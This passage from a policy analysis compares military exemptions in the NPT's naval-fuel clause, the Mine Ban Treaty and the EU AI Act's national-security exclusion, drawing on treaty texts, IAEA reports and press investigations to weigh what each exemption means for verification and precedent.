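1. The state tells the IAEA about the military activity. It must make clear that it has not already promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes, for example as a condition of buying it.
2. It also promises not to use the material for nuclear weapons or other explosive devices while safeguards are off.
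3. The state and the IAEA agree on an arrangement that identifies, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
4. Safeguards lapse, but only while the material is in the military activity. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, and of any exports.
5. Safeguards resume as soon as the state returns the material to a peaceful activity.

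The IAEA must give its agreement "as promptly as possible", and that agreement covers only timing, procedures and reporting. The agency cannot approve or reject the military use itself, or demand classified knowledge of it.

How far inspectors can follow the uranium depends on when step 4 begins. If safeguards lapse only when a finished reactor goes into the submarine, inspectors can follow it almost to the dockside. But if they lapse when uranium enters the fuel factory, a state could keep some back while the material is still easy to divide. When negotiators drafted the clause, the official US interpretation was narrow, holding that enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel are never military uses in themselves. On this reading, a state must keep both under safeguards even if the product is for a submarine. In her introduction to the volume by Lobner and colleagues, Sharon Squassoni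 goes further, arguing that only the use of the fuel aboard the vessel is inherently military. Paragraph 14 does not settle whether making the fuel also counts as a military use.

It is also unclear who must agree to an arrangement on the IAEA's behalf. VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, notes that the Director General's original proposal would have required approval from the 35-member Board of Governors. The final text mentions only "the Agency". According to an earlier edition of the IAEA's glossary, the Agency would submit any arrangement to the Board for "prior approval", but the 2022 edition mentions only reporting it. The glossary has no legal force, so this change doesn't settle the question, but it is relevant to states that want the Board to vote.

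### How many bombs' worth is in one submarine?

Uranium is highly enriched (HEU) when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA measures the risk in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is the approximate amount of material with which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For HEU this is 25 kg of uranium-235, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*.

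American naval reactors use uranium enriched to 93 or 97 per cent, according to NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear risks. Navies keep the weight of their reactor cores secret. Independent estimates for a Virginia-class attack submarine, the type that Australia plans to buy first, are usually around half a tonne of HEU. Taking 500 kg at 93 per cent:

- uranium-235 in one core: 500 kg × 0.93 = 465 kg
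- significant quantities in one core: 465 ÷ 25 = 18.6
- significant quantities in a fleet of eight, if all the cores are alike: 8 × 18.6 ≈ 149

Even if the estimate is twice the true figure, each boat would hold about nine significant quantities. The model agreement lets a state ask the IAEA to exempt small stocks from safeguards for any reason, but for plutonium and HEU it caps the exemption at one kilogram of plutonium and uranium-235 combined. Unlike the chemical treaty, which has a one-tonne cap, Paragraph 14 has no cap, so it covers any amount of fuel that is really for submarines.

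These figures measure how much material is involved, not how easily a state could turn it into a weapon. That depends on the form in which the state receives the uranium and on its other nuclear facilities. Australia and Brazil differ greatly in these respects.

### Australia: sealed reactors from abroad

AUKUS is a defence partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, announced in September 2021. Under it, Australia will replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones carrying conventional weapons. Australia plans to acquire three American Virginia-class boats from the early 2030s and may seek two more. The first boat built in Australia, to a new British design, should follow in the early 2040s.

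*Combined Statements of the Australia, the US, and the UK on AUKUS* (2025), published by Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, contains the partners' fullest answer to critics. Australia will receive its fuel inside complete, welded power units that never need refuelling. It will not enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or make fuel for the submarines, and a treaty between the three countries, in force since January 2025, forbids it to. The treaty also bars Britain and the United States from transferring any nuclear material until Australia has a paragraph 14 arrangement with the IAEA. Opening a power unit would be complex and highly visible, and would disable the submarine. Anyone who removed the fuel would need a chemical plant to make it usable in a weapon. Australia has no such plant, and IAEA inspectors can look for a hidden one.

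In *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), the IAEA's Director General reports that Australia has submitted early design information for its planned submarine facilities and that inspectors have already visited the construction site and a naval base. Inspectors have since taken environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work, and they study satellite images of the declared sites. Australia and the IAEA are also discussing how the agency would verify the fuel before safeguards lapse, and when safeguards would resume.

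For Australia alone, this is a persuasive reply. An inspector would have to keep track of about eight very large sealed objects, and a missing one would be hard to hide. Knowing what is inside them is harder. The three governments have agreed to protect classified information about naval reactors from disclosure, including to the IAEA, so inspectors might have to take the supplier's word for how much uranium a unit contains. The IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the People's Republic of China* (2025) reports that a workshop China held in April 2025 discussed one possible remedy, an "information barrier". This instrument measures a secret object but shows the inspector only whether the result matches what the owner declared.

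The problem returns when the submarine retires. A reactor uses up uranium-235 as it runs, so to check the spent fuel against the original amount, inspectors must know how hard the navy ran the reactor. Navies keep this secret because it helps show where a submarine has been and how fast it travelled. Virginia-class cores last for the life of the boat, roughly three decades, so inspectors may not have to make this check until the 2050s or later.

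At the 2025 meeting where the partners made their case, Corinne Kitsell, Britain's ambassador to the IAEA, said the arrangement would "not remove nuclear material from IAEA oversight". She also said that calling paragraph 14 a loophole was often a deliberate attempt to mislead. The drafters foresaw naval reactors, so she is right on that point. However, the heading of paragraph 14 refers to the "non-application of safeguards", and whatever oversight remains will depend on an unfinished arrangement. In June 2026, *Agenda item 11* (2026), from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, described the talks as still under way, with a further round held in Australia that March.

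### Brazil: fuel made at home

Brazil is designing its own submarine and reactor and will make the fuel in its own plants, so it has the enrichment capability that Australia has promised not to acquire. Brazil plans to use uranium enriched to below 20 per cent, which no one could use directly in a bomb, so the IAEA sets a higher significant quantity for it, at 75 kg of uranium-235. But a country that can enrich uranium for a submarine can enrich it further, so inspectors have more to monitor than a set of sealed units.

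Ma and von Hippel (2001) wrote that Brazil's navy developed the means to make HEU in the 1980s, nominally for submarines but probably also to keep open the option of a weapon. Brazil had not yet joined the NPT, so it could not have been using paragraph 14. The episode shows that a submarine programme gives a navy a plausible reason to enrich uranium, whatever agreement is in force.

Brazil has since accepted safeguards on all its fuel plants from the IAEA and from ABACC, a joint agency with Argentina. Under paragraph 14 of the standard agreement, safeguards stop while the material is in use for propulsion, but Article 13 of Brazil's agreement provides for "special procedures" during that time. Von Hippel, in his essay for Lobner and colleagues, thinks this wording may let the IAEA negotiate unobtrusive checks during that period. Academics have proposed keeping the uranium under full safeguards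 until fuel-making begins, then relying on seals and cameras where the fuel's design is secret.

The Director General's companion report on Brazil, *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), shows Brazil and the IAEA taking this approach. Brazil proposed procedures in May 2022, and the IAEA responded with measures meant to protect secrets while showing that no fuel had gone missing. In September 2024, inspectors tested a method for checking the design of Brazil's land-based prototype reactor without exposing sensitive parts. The talks had sped up by November 2025, according to *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2025). If they succeed, Brazil's arrangement may be the more useful model because it will have to cover the whole process of making fuel.

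### The argument about precedent

China leads the opposition to AUKUS at the IAEA. The summary of its workshop calls the transfer of weapon-grade uranium to a country without nuclear weapons unprecedented and argues that all member states should help decide how to interpret a clause that nobody has used. By China's count, the topic had appeared on the agendas of the Board and the IAEA's General Conference seventeen times between November 2021 and May 2025. In *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners*, delivered to the Board in November 2025, Kitsell (2025) objected that China's agenda item implied a breach where none existed, and added that every state has the right to negotiate its safeguards with the IAEA in confidence.

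China is not a neutral critic, since it keeps its own nuclear submarines outside IAEA inspection as a nuclear-weapon state and would probably face Australia's in a Pacific war. But independent specialists had the same worry long before AUKUS. Ma and von Hippel warned in 2001 that a state could withdraw uranium from inspection on the pretext of making military fuel, use some of it for weapons, and turn inspectors away by citing military secrets. Squassoni points out that a submarine programme gives any state a credible reason to enrich uranium to any level. Iran has expressed interest in nuclear submarines, and so has South Korea, which once had a secret weapons programme. In October 2025 President Trump said he had approved South Korea's plan to build one.

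The AUKUS partners reply that they do not intend to create a model for anyone else. *Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, argues that a single approach would not work because programmes differ so much. This is true, but it does little to answer the worry about precedent. The partners' best arguments are that Australia will receive welded units and will not enrich uranium, but paragraph 14 requires neither. A later applicant with its own enrichment plants could cite Australia's arrangement as proof that the IAEA accepts naval secrecy, while offering none of the features that made Australia's case safe. The Board could reduce this risk by stating which features it relied on. So far the Director General has promised only to send it the finished arrangement for "appropriate action", which leaves open whether the Board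 could refuse.

The clause's long disuse was therefore never good evidence that it was harmless. Canada considered nuclear submarines in the 1980s and dropped the plan partly because of cost and American pressure, not because the NPT prevented it. For fifty years any member could have cited paragraph 14 as a lawful reason to produce bomb-grade uranium, but few had the money or the engineers to do so. States would probably use a similar clause for military AI sooner, since many more can afford to train or modify a model than can build a submarine reactor.

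Accounting would also be harder for AI than for nuclear fuel. Inspectors can at least compare the amount of uranium that goes into a submarine with the smaller amount that comes out. They could perhaps count the chips that a defence ministry took out of a monitored data centre, but they couldn't see what it ran on them. A ministry could also return a borrowed model unchanged and keep a copy that it had trained to design weapons.

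## The landmine ban: a treaty that refused military exemptions

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is the closest precedent for a red line with no military exemption. Even in war, its members may not use antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person touches or approaches them. The United States asked for exemptions in the last round of negotiations, failed to get them and has never joined. Between December 2025 and February 2026, five members that border Russia withdrew. Ukraine, which cannot lawfully leave while it is at war, claims to have suspended its obligations.

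### The ban and its one allowance

Under Article 1, members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear their mined land within ten. Article 19 rules out reservations, which let a state opt out of part of a treaty when it joins. A government therefore cannot join the treaty and keep an exception for one dangerous border.

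The treaty's definition excludes mines that only a vehicle sets off and mines that a soldier detonates by command, so armies may still use them. But armies cannot justify using a banned mine by calling its purpose defensive.

Article 3 of the treaty, as published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, lets members keep some mines to develop methods of detecting, clearing and destroying mines, and to train people in those methods. They may keep no more than "the minimum number absolutely necessary" for these purposes. The treaty gives no figure, but delegates at Oslo spoke of hundreds or thousands, not tens of thousands.

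*Landmine Monitor 2025*, from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, counted 62 members that keep mines under this rule. Bangladesh and Finland each had more than 12,000, and another 21 states had more than 1,000 each, for a total of at least 45,000. How many mines members need depends on how many they use up in training, and earlier editions named some members that had never reported using any. The allowance has still done little harm, because the quantities are small. Finland's 12,000 mines equal about nine per kilometre of its border with Russia.

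Article 20 of the treaty lets a member withdraw six months after giving notice and explaining its reasons. If the member is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it stays bound until the conflict is over. This prevents members from leaving during a war, when their armies are most likely to want mines.

### What the United States asked for at Oslo

Most of the governments at Oslo had settled on a total ban before the United States joined the talks. Ninety-seven governments signed a declaration in Brussels in June 1997 calling for a comprehensive treaty based on an Austrian draft, according to a history of the talks on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. Leklem reports in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty* that the United States did not announce it would take part until 18 August. The final round opened two weeks later.

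Garamone (1997), writing for the US defence department, mentions two American requests, but press reports add two more:

- **Korea.** The United States wanted to keep its mines along the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea.
- **Delay.** It wanted nine years to phase out antipersonnel mines elsewhere.
- **Definition.** It wanted to exempt its "smart" mine systems, as The Irish Times reported in *US refuses to sign landmine ban treaty*. These scatter antipersonnel mines around anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from removing them, and the mines disable themselves after a set time.
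- **Exit.** It wanted victims of aggression to be able to leave after six months, according to Salon (1997).

The American case had some merit. About 30,000 US troops were stationed in South Korea, and the mines protecting them lay in a fortified strip where few civilians walked. Mines that deactivate themselves are also much less likely to maim a farmer years after a war. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, argued that America had "unique responsibilities" for defending peace and freedom around the world. On this view, an exception for the least harmful uses was worth granting to bring the strongest military power into the treaty.

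The Spokesman-Review reported that other delegations thought the changes would gut the treaty. It would have been hard to limit an exception to Korea. Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea still tell the UN that they support the treaty's humanitarian aims but cannot join because of their own security needs, and each could have asked for an exception too. The United States also had no veto, because the conference could decide by a two-thirds majority.

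President Clinton announced on 17 September that he would not sign, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day without the American changes. Time's *No clean sweep for mines* quotes a retired general who thought Clinton "couldn't take on the Chiefs" (the heads of the armed forces), and judges that the Senate would never have ratified the treaty against their advice. Clinton proposed separate talks at the disarmament conference in Geneva, starting with a ban on exports by large producers such as Russia and China. Those talks would have included the powers missing from Oslo, but the Geneva conference works by consensus and has never produced a mine ban.

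### The ban in numbers

The treaty now has 162 members, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises Landmine Monitor 2026. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Ninety-four members have finished destroying their stockpiles, and 32 have cleared all their known minefields. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines for destroying stockpiles by more than fifteen years. Human Rights Watch helped to found the campaign that publishes the Monitor, so it is not a neutral judge of the treaty, but the reduction in stockpiles would still be large even if these figures were considerably overstated.

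Casualty figures are a poorer measure of compliance. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, but half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty. The total also includes casualties from unexploded shells and from mines laid in earlier wars.

Accusations are easier to investigate under a total ban than under a purpose test. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of laying mines that had injured Thai soldiers on their shared border. Cambodia replied that the mines were old and lay on its own side. A British mine expert who studied photographs thought they had been in the ground for a few months at most. The two governments disagree about facts an investigator could establish, such as the age and position of the mines, and neither can argue that it laid mines lawfully for defence. But members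 have to be willing to investigate, and by October 2025 the dispute had got no further than an exchange of letters through the UN Secretary-General.

### Five withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They wrote that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in their weapons. Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April, saying that Finland faced no immediate military threat but that withdrawal would give it more ways to prepare for change. These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history.

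| State | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect | Announced plans for mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire a new stockpile |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Develop or acquire them |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Produce them |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Produce one million, starting in 2028 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Acquire almost 15 million from Polish manufacturers |

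The figures for Finland and Poland come from The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), which also reports that Polish officials have raised the idea of exporting mines to allies. If both countries carry out their plans, they will acquire nearly 16 million mines, more than a quarter as many as members destroyed under the treaty.

The military need was less clear than the ministers suggested. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against withdrawing from the treaty. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that other weapons were more effective and that minefields need watching around the clock. In December 2024, three months before the joint statement, the commander of Estonia's forces told a parliamentary committee that they could defend the country without leaving it. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that they did not consider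 antipersonnel mines a critical capability. The ministers may still have been right, since governments may weigh political risks that a general does not, but these assessments make it hard to claim that the ban had left the three armies unable to do their work.

At least 22 members, including Germany, Britain, Canada and Norway, expressed concern at the withdrawals. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that the consensus against the weapon was starting to fracture. Even so, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines called the public reaction of other members "relatively muted". The five states had lawfully used their right under the treaty to withdraw, so anyone who objected could do little beyond asking them to reconsider.

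### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not take the same route, because Article 20 would have kept it bound until its war with Russia ended. Instead, it notified the UN on 18 July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Russia, which never joined, had laid at least thirteen types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (2025) reports that military analysts believe freedom from the ban could help Ukraine slow Russian advances.

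Ukraine bases its legal argument on a rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that lets a state suspend some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine says it accepted the mine ban because it relied on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States pledged not to use force against it.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention makes this rule inapplicable in armed conflict. That is an overstatement, because Article 73 only leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects a treaty. The campaign argues more convincingly that the mine ban applies to all wars, whoever starts them, and that Ukraine knew this when it joined. An invasion can hardly be an unforeseen circumstance for a treaty about weapons of war. Human Rights Watch also considers the suspension unlawful and Ukraine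 still fully bound by the treaty.

Legal objections have not changed Ukraine's conduct. In its official report to the other members for 2024, Ukraine denied that anyone in the country produced antipersonnel mines. Volunteers were meanwhile raising money online to 3D-print 10,000 mines for drones to drop. Landmine Monitor 2026 concludes that Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used such mines. The American proposal of 1997 would have let Ukraine, as a victim of aggression, lawfully withdraw after six months. Because the conference rejected that proposal, Ukraine remained legally bound, but the treaty did not prevent it from using the mines.

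### Did the refusal strengthen the ban?

Supporters of the treaty argue that its simplicity created a norm strong enough to influence governments that never joined. The UN votes on it every year, and in 2024, 173 countries voted in favour, 14 abstained and only Russia voted against. Until the recent withdrawals, every NATO member except the United States belonged to the treaty. Of the 31 governments outside it in 2025, the Monitor found only four that had laid antipersonnel mines since mid-2024.

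Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A vote for a UN resolution commits a government to little, and all five departing states had voted for this one. Finland joined a Nordic statement reaffirming its commitment less than six months before it announced it would leave. The low number of users is better evidence, but many governments outside the treaty were not fighting a war in which they might have wanted mines.

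American conduct supports both sides of the argument. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have caused that decision. In 2022, however, the Biden administration promised not to help anyone do what the treaty forbids, except in connection with the Korean Peninsula. The United States had largely accepted the ban, with the exception that negotiators in Oslo had refused. It abandoned this restraint in late 2024, when it twice sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine at Ukraine's request. In 2025 the Trump administration reversed earlier limits on American use, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). If the United States had joined the treaty, even with a Korean exception, it would have had to withdraw or break the law to send mines to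 Ukraine.

Refusing exemptions therefore had a real cost, but it doesn't explain why the other large military powers stayed out. Neither Russia nor China offered to join in exchange for an exception at Oslo. An older agreement, a protocol to the UN convention on conventional weapons, gives a better idea of what a more permissive rule could achieve. It restricts how armies use mines but does not ban them, and its members include Russia, the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea. Membership did not stop Russia from mining large parts of Ukraine. (States have also used this convention for their talks on autonomous weapons.)

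Article 20 prevents a member that is already at war from leaving until the war ends, so a government that fears invasion has reason to leave early, as Finland did. Even if Finland could have left during a war, it would have had almost no mines on the day of an attack, because the treaty bans production and stockpiling. Threatened members still had a choice, since Norway also borders Russia and it stayed and criticised the withdrawals. Anyone who writes an exit clause for an AI agreement will have to consider the same incentive to leave early.

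The evidence cannot show whether the treaty would have saved more lives if the Oslo conference had accepted the exemptions. It does suggest that an exception for Korea alone would not have kept Finland or Poland in the treaty. Keeping them would have required an exception for any state that felt threatened, which would have allowed such states to keep their stockpiles while remaining members.

The American demands also differed from the protective exemption in the chemical treaty, because the United States wanted to keep using landmines. Article 3 of the landmine treaty already let armies study mines and train people to remove them. The United States, Russia and China all accepted a ban on chemical weapons without a right to keep using them, so refusing to exempt military use is not enough by itself to keep the large powers out of a treaty. Much depends on whether their armed forces still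 expect to need the weapon.

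## The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention: national security left out of scope

European governments left defence and national security out of their first laws on AI, whereas the negotiators at Oslo refused to exempt armies and lost the support of the United States. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans eight practices, including social scoring and AI that harms people by manipulating them. These bans do not apply when an army or intelligence service uses such a system for defence or national security.

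The Act does not contain the red lines that scientists have proposed, such as bans on AI that helps to make weapons of mass destruction or that escapes human control. It does require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU's code of practice for these developers lists CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks. Still, the Act's bans are binding in 27 states, so its history is good evidence of what European governments ask for when AI rules could affect their security services.

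### What Article 2(3) leaves out

Article 2 sets the Act's scope, and its third paragraph contains the exclusion. Holistic AI's copy of the current text, *Article 2*, incorporates the amendments that the EU made in 2026 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. They left this paragraph alone. It has three parts:

- The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whichever body they entrust with the work.
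- It does not apply to AI systems that someone sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".
- It does not apply to systems outside the EU market whose output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes. A European intelligence service could therefore buy analysis from a system that runs abroad.

Two phrases make the exclusion broad. It applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service as well as the service itself. It also covers use "with or without modification", so an army that buys an ordinary commercial product and uses it unchanged is exempt too.

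The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. A company that offers the same product to the armed forces and the police has not put it on the market exclusively for defence, so it must comply with the Act, although the armed forces that buy it need not.

The Act's introductory notes, called recitals, give the reasons. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, international law is a better framework than EU law for AI in military activities, including the use of lethal force. The recital justifies the national-security exclusion on two grounds. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the work has its own "operational needs". Those needs are real, because the Act relies on technical files, inspections by market regulators and an EU database of high-risk systems, and an intelligence service that had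 to register its tools in this way would reveal to its targets what to avoid.

Article 2(3) excludes only AI *systems*, while the same article's exclusions for research cover "AI systems or AI models". The difference matters because the Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately from the systems that companies build on them. A developer that sells such a model on the open market must document it, even if a defence ministry is among the customers. If the model poses what the Act calls "systemic risk", the developer must also assess its risks. The Act's requirements for a model made only for a defence ministry are less clear. The ministry could argue that the first part of Article 2(3) protects it, and no court has ruled on the point.

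### A tracking model and its three buyers

Suppose a company trains a model that follows people and vehicles from one camera to the next. It first sells the model to an army, which uses it to guard bases and track enemy patrols. The purpose is exclusively military, so the Act does not apply, and the company does not have to show any EU regulator which footage it trained the model on or how often the model confuses two people.

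If the border police then want to use the model, the Act applies because their work is not military. If the company sells it to them, the company must comply, because it has put the model on the market for a purpose the Act covers. If the army lends it to them, even briefly, the police must make sure it complies before they use it, because Recital 24 also covers temporary use. Software that detects or recognises people at a border is on the Act's list of high-risk systems. Once the duties for such systems take effect, the responsible party will have to manage the model's risks, document its training data and put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements.

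A shopping centre then buys the model. If the centre only counts visitors, the Act imposes few requirements. Using the model to read its shop assistants' emotions would break the ban on emotion recognition at work, and adding software that infers customers' race or religion from their faces would break another ban. The army could do both with its own copy, before and after the sale, and stay outside the Act.

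The rule that brings a system back into scope does limit the exclusion, because it stops a company from avoiding the Act by calling a product military and then selling it to the police. But the rule applies late. In *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi says that by the time a military system reaches civilian buyers, regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data and trained the system. If the company in the example used classified drone video, it could not show the footage to the border police's regulator even if it wanted to.

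Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disagreed that military AI goes unsupervised. He pointed out that defence buyers already impose procurement, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice. His reply is fair on reliability, since an army wants a tracker that works, but weaker on the rights of the people tracked, because an army does not test for those when it buys equipment to use against an enemy.

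The EU also funds some of this technology. Besliu cites two European Defence Fund projects: FaRADAI, which received €18 million to develop AI for military settings with little data, and EU-GUARDIAN, which received €13.5 million to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. Companies in both also make dual-use products. One of them, HENSOLDT, said neither its mission computers nor its military sensors had gone into civilian use. A Commission spokesman told her that the fund supports research and development "and does not go further than that", and no EU body tracks the resulting systems once a project ends.

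### Exceptions for the police are a different thing

Newspapers often confuse the exclusion with the Act's exceptions for police. Those exceptions are conditional and appear in Article 5, which contains the eight bans. Four of the bans have no exceptions for anyone: those on manipulation, on exploiting vulnerable people, on social scoring, and on building facial-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately.

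| Banned practice | What the Act still permits |
|---|---|
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexuality | Labelling or filtering biometric data that was lawfully acquired, including for police work |
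| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Live facial recognition, or similar remote identification, in public places for law enforcement | Searching for victims of certain crimes and missing people; preventing a specific threat to life or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in listed serious crimes |

Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a critical study of police AI, sets out what a police force must do before it uses live facial recognition. National law must allow the use. The force must assess the effect on fundamental rights, limit the search by time, place and person, and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency it may start without permission, but it must ask within 24 hours and, if refused, stop and delete the results. It must also tell the supervisory authority about each use.

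An intelligence service that ran the same search over the same crowd would have none of these duties under the Act. When police use an exception, they create a record of permissions and notifications that a court or journalist might later examine, but the national-security exclusion requires no such record. Statewatch considers the police exceptions far too generous, though they do come with controls, as does the chemical treaty's allowance for protective work.

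The European Commission tried to draw the boundary between the two in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* of February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. They place all ordinary police work inside the Act, including the prevention of threats to public security. The Act also covers the EU's police agency, Europol, and its border agency, Frontex. But if an intelligence agency hires a private company to identify people in public to gather intelligence, the company's work is outside the Act.

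Whether the Act applies therefore depends on what an AI system is used for, not on who uses it. But the same purpose can count as both law enforcement and national security. The Act allows police to use live facial recognition, under supervision, to prevent a terrorist attack. Preventing such an attack is also the Court's standard example of national security, which would put the same operation outside that supervision. The Act does not require the police to disclose to anyone which classification they have chosen.

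### How governments won the exclusion

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act excluded only AI made or used exclusively for military purposes. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate laws, adopted a position in December 2022 that extended the exclusion to national security.

*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) reconstructs part of what happened using more than 100 documents from closed meetings of member states' ambassadors. According to the minutes of 18 November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". At a later meeting Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position.

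These nine governments, out of 27, were enough to block the law in the Council. Blocking takes at least four states with over 35 per cent of the EU's population, and these nine have about 43 per cent. Nothing in the published extracts shows that they threatened to use this power, though they probably would not have needed to.

The European Parliament resisted the Council's proposed exemptions. Biometric Update's *AI Act exemptions, cut-outs and broad mandates top issues* reports that in October 2023 Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, named them as one of three major obstacles to a deal. Final talks opened on 6 December 2023 and lasted a day and a half. An official in the room told Maggiore and colleagues that negotiators reached the prohibitions only at six in the morning, after working all night. A source on the Parliament's side said of the national-security exclusion,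 "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it".

Civil-society groups had objected for months. ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (November 2023), a joint statement, called the exemption an "unjustifiably broad loophole". The groups expected authorities to claim national security for work that was really law enforcement. An opinion article, EUobserver's *The AI Act should not contain exemptions for 'national security'*, objected that the term has no agreed definition, so any exemption based on it is vague. Both objections are about who decides what national security means, not about armies having AI.

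Police forces lobbied separately. A Europol document obtained by Statewatch credits an informal group of senior officers, the European Clearing Board, with "important changes" to the Council's position on biometrics and on exceptions for law enforcement. Lobbyists tend to overstate their own success, so the claim may be exaggerated. But it shows that the police expected the Act to bind them and wanted less strict rules, whereas governments wanted their security services to be fully exempt.

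The minutes are strong evidence of what ambassadors wanted, but the investigation is less reliable on what the law allows. Maggiore and colleagues write that police with national-security concerns could now freely target climate demonstrations with AI surveillance. They do not address whether a climate demonstration can be a matter of national security, which the Commission's guidelines make doubtful. They also quote Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, who expects the exemptions to have little effect because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, a legal scholar in Brussels, was less reassured because such protections usually apply only after someone's rights have been violated.

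### Does the exclusion contradict the EU Court?

The EU treaty already makes national security the sole responsibility of the member states. France still had to fight for a clause repeating this because the Court of Justice has read the treaty more narrowly than governments would like.

Two judgments of 6 October 2020 are the main authorities. *Privacy International* concerned a British law that let ministers order telephone and internet companies to hand bulk data to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned, among other things, French rules requiring companies to store everyone's traffic and location data. The Court rejected the governments' argument that EU privacy law did not apply because the purpose was national security. It held that this aim "cannot render EU law inapplicable", and that a law requiring private companies to store or hand over data falls under EU rules.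 EU privacy law does not apply if an agency intercepts messages with its own equipment and requires nothing of any company.

The AI Act, by contrast, excludes national-security work by both companies and agencies. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, concludes in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that this clause arguably contradicts the Court's case law, which ranks above the Act. She sees the clause as the latest step in a long dispute. Governments had tried almost the same wording in 2021, in a proposed electronic privacy regulation that the EU never adopted.

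The weak point in her argument is that the Court was deciding in 2020 whether governments could escape a privacy law that covered the companies. It did not hold that the EU must regulate everything it can. Lawmakers writing a new law on AI can choose to leave out some companies' work, much as they left out private hobbyists. So it's far from certain that the Court would strike down Article 2(3).

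It is much harder to answer the narrower argument that Article 2(3) stands but a government cannot bring a system within it just by invoking national security. The Court interprets security exceptions strictly and requires a government that relies on one to justify doing so. In *La Quadrature du Net*, it defined national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including the prevention of activities that could seriously destabilise a country. The Commission's guidelines repeat this definition and add that road safety and the running of the courts do not qualify.

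The definition is hard to apply. The Court distinguishes a threat to national security from the general risk of serious crime by its nature, gravity and circumstances. Vogiatzoglou points out that the difference is partly one of time, which is hard to build into a product. If a city is attacked and the government turns on the tracking model to find the rest of the cell, that is national security by almost any definition. If the cameras are still running two years later in case of another attack, the purpose has at some point become ordinary public security and the Act has begun to apply. Nobody can say exactly when that happened, and the company that sold the model could not have known the date in advance.

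Other law applies whatever happens to Article 2(3). The Court's rulings on privacy still bind companies that supply personal data to security services. If an intelligence agency ordered the shopping centre to hand over its footage, EU data-protection law would cover the handover, even though the AI Act would not cover the agency's analysis of it.

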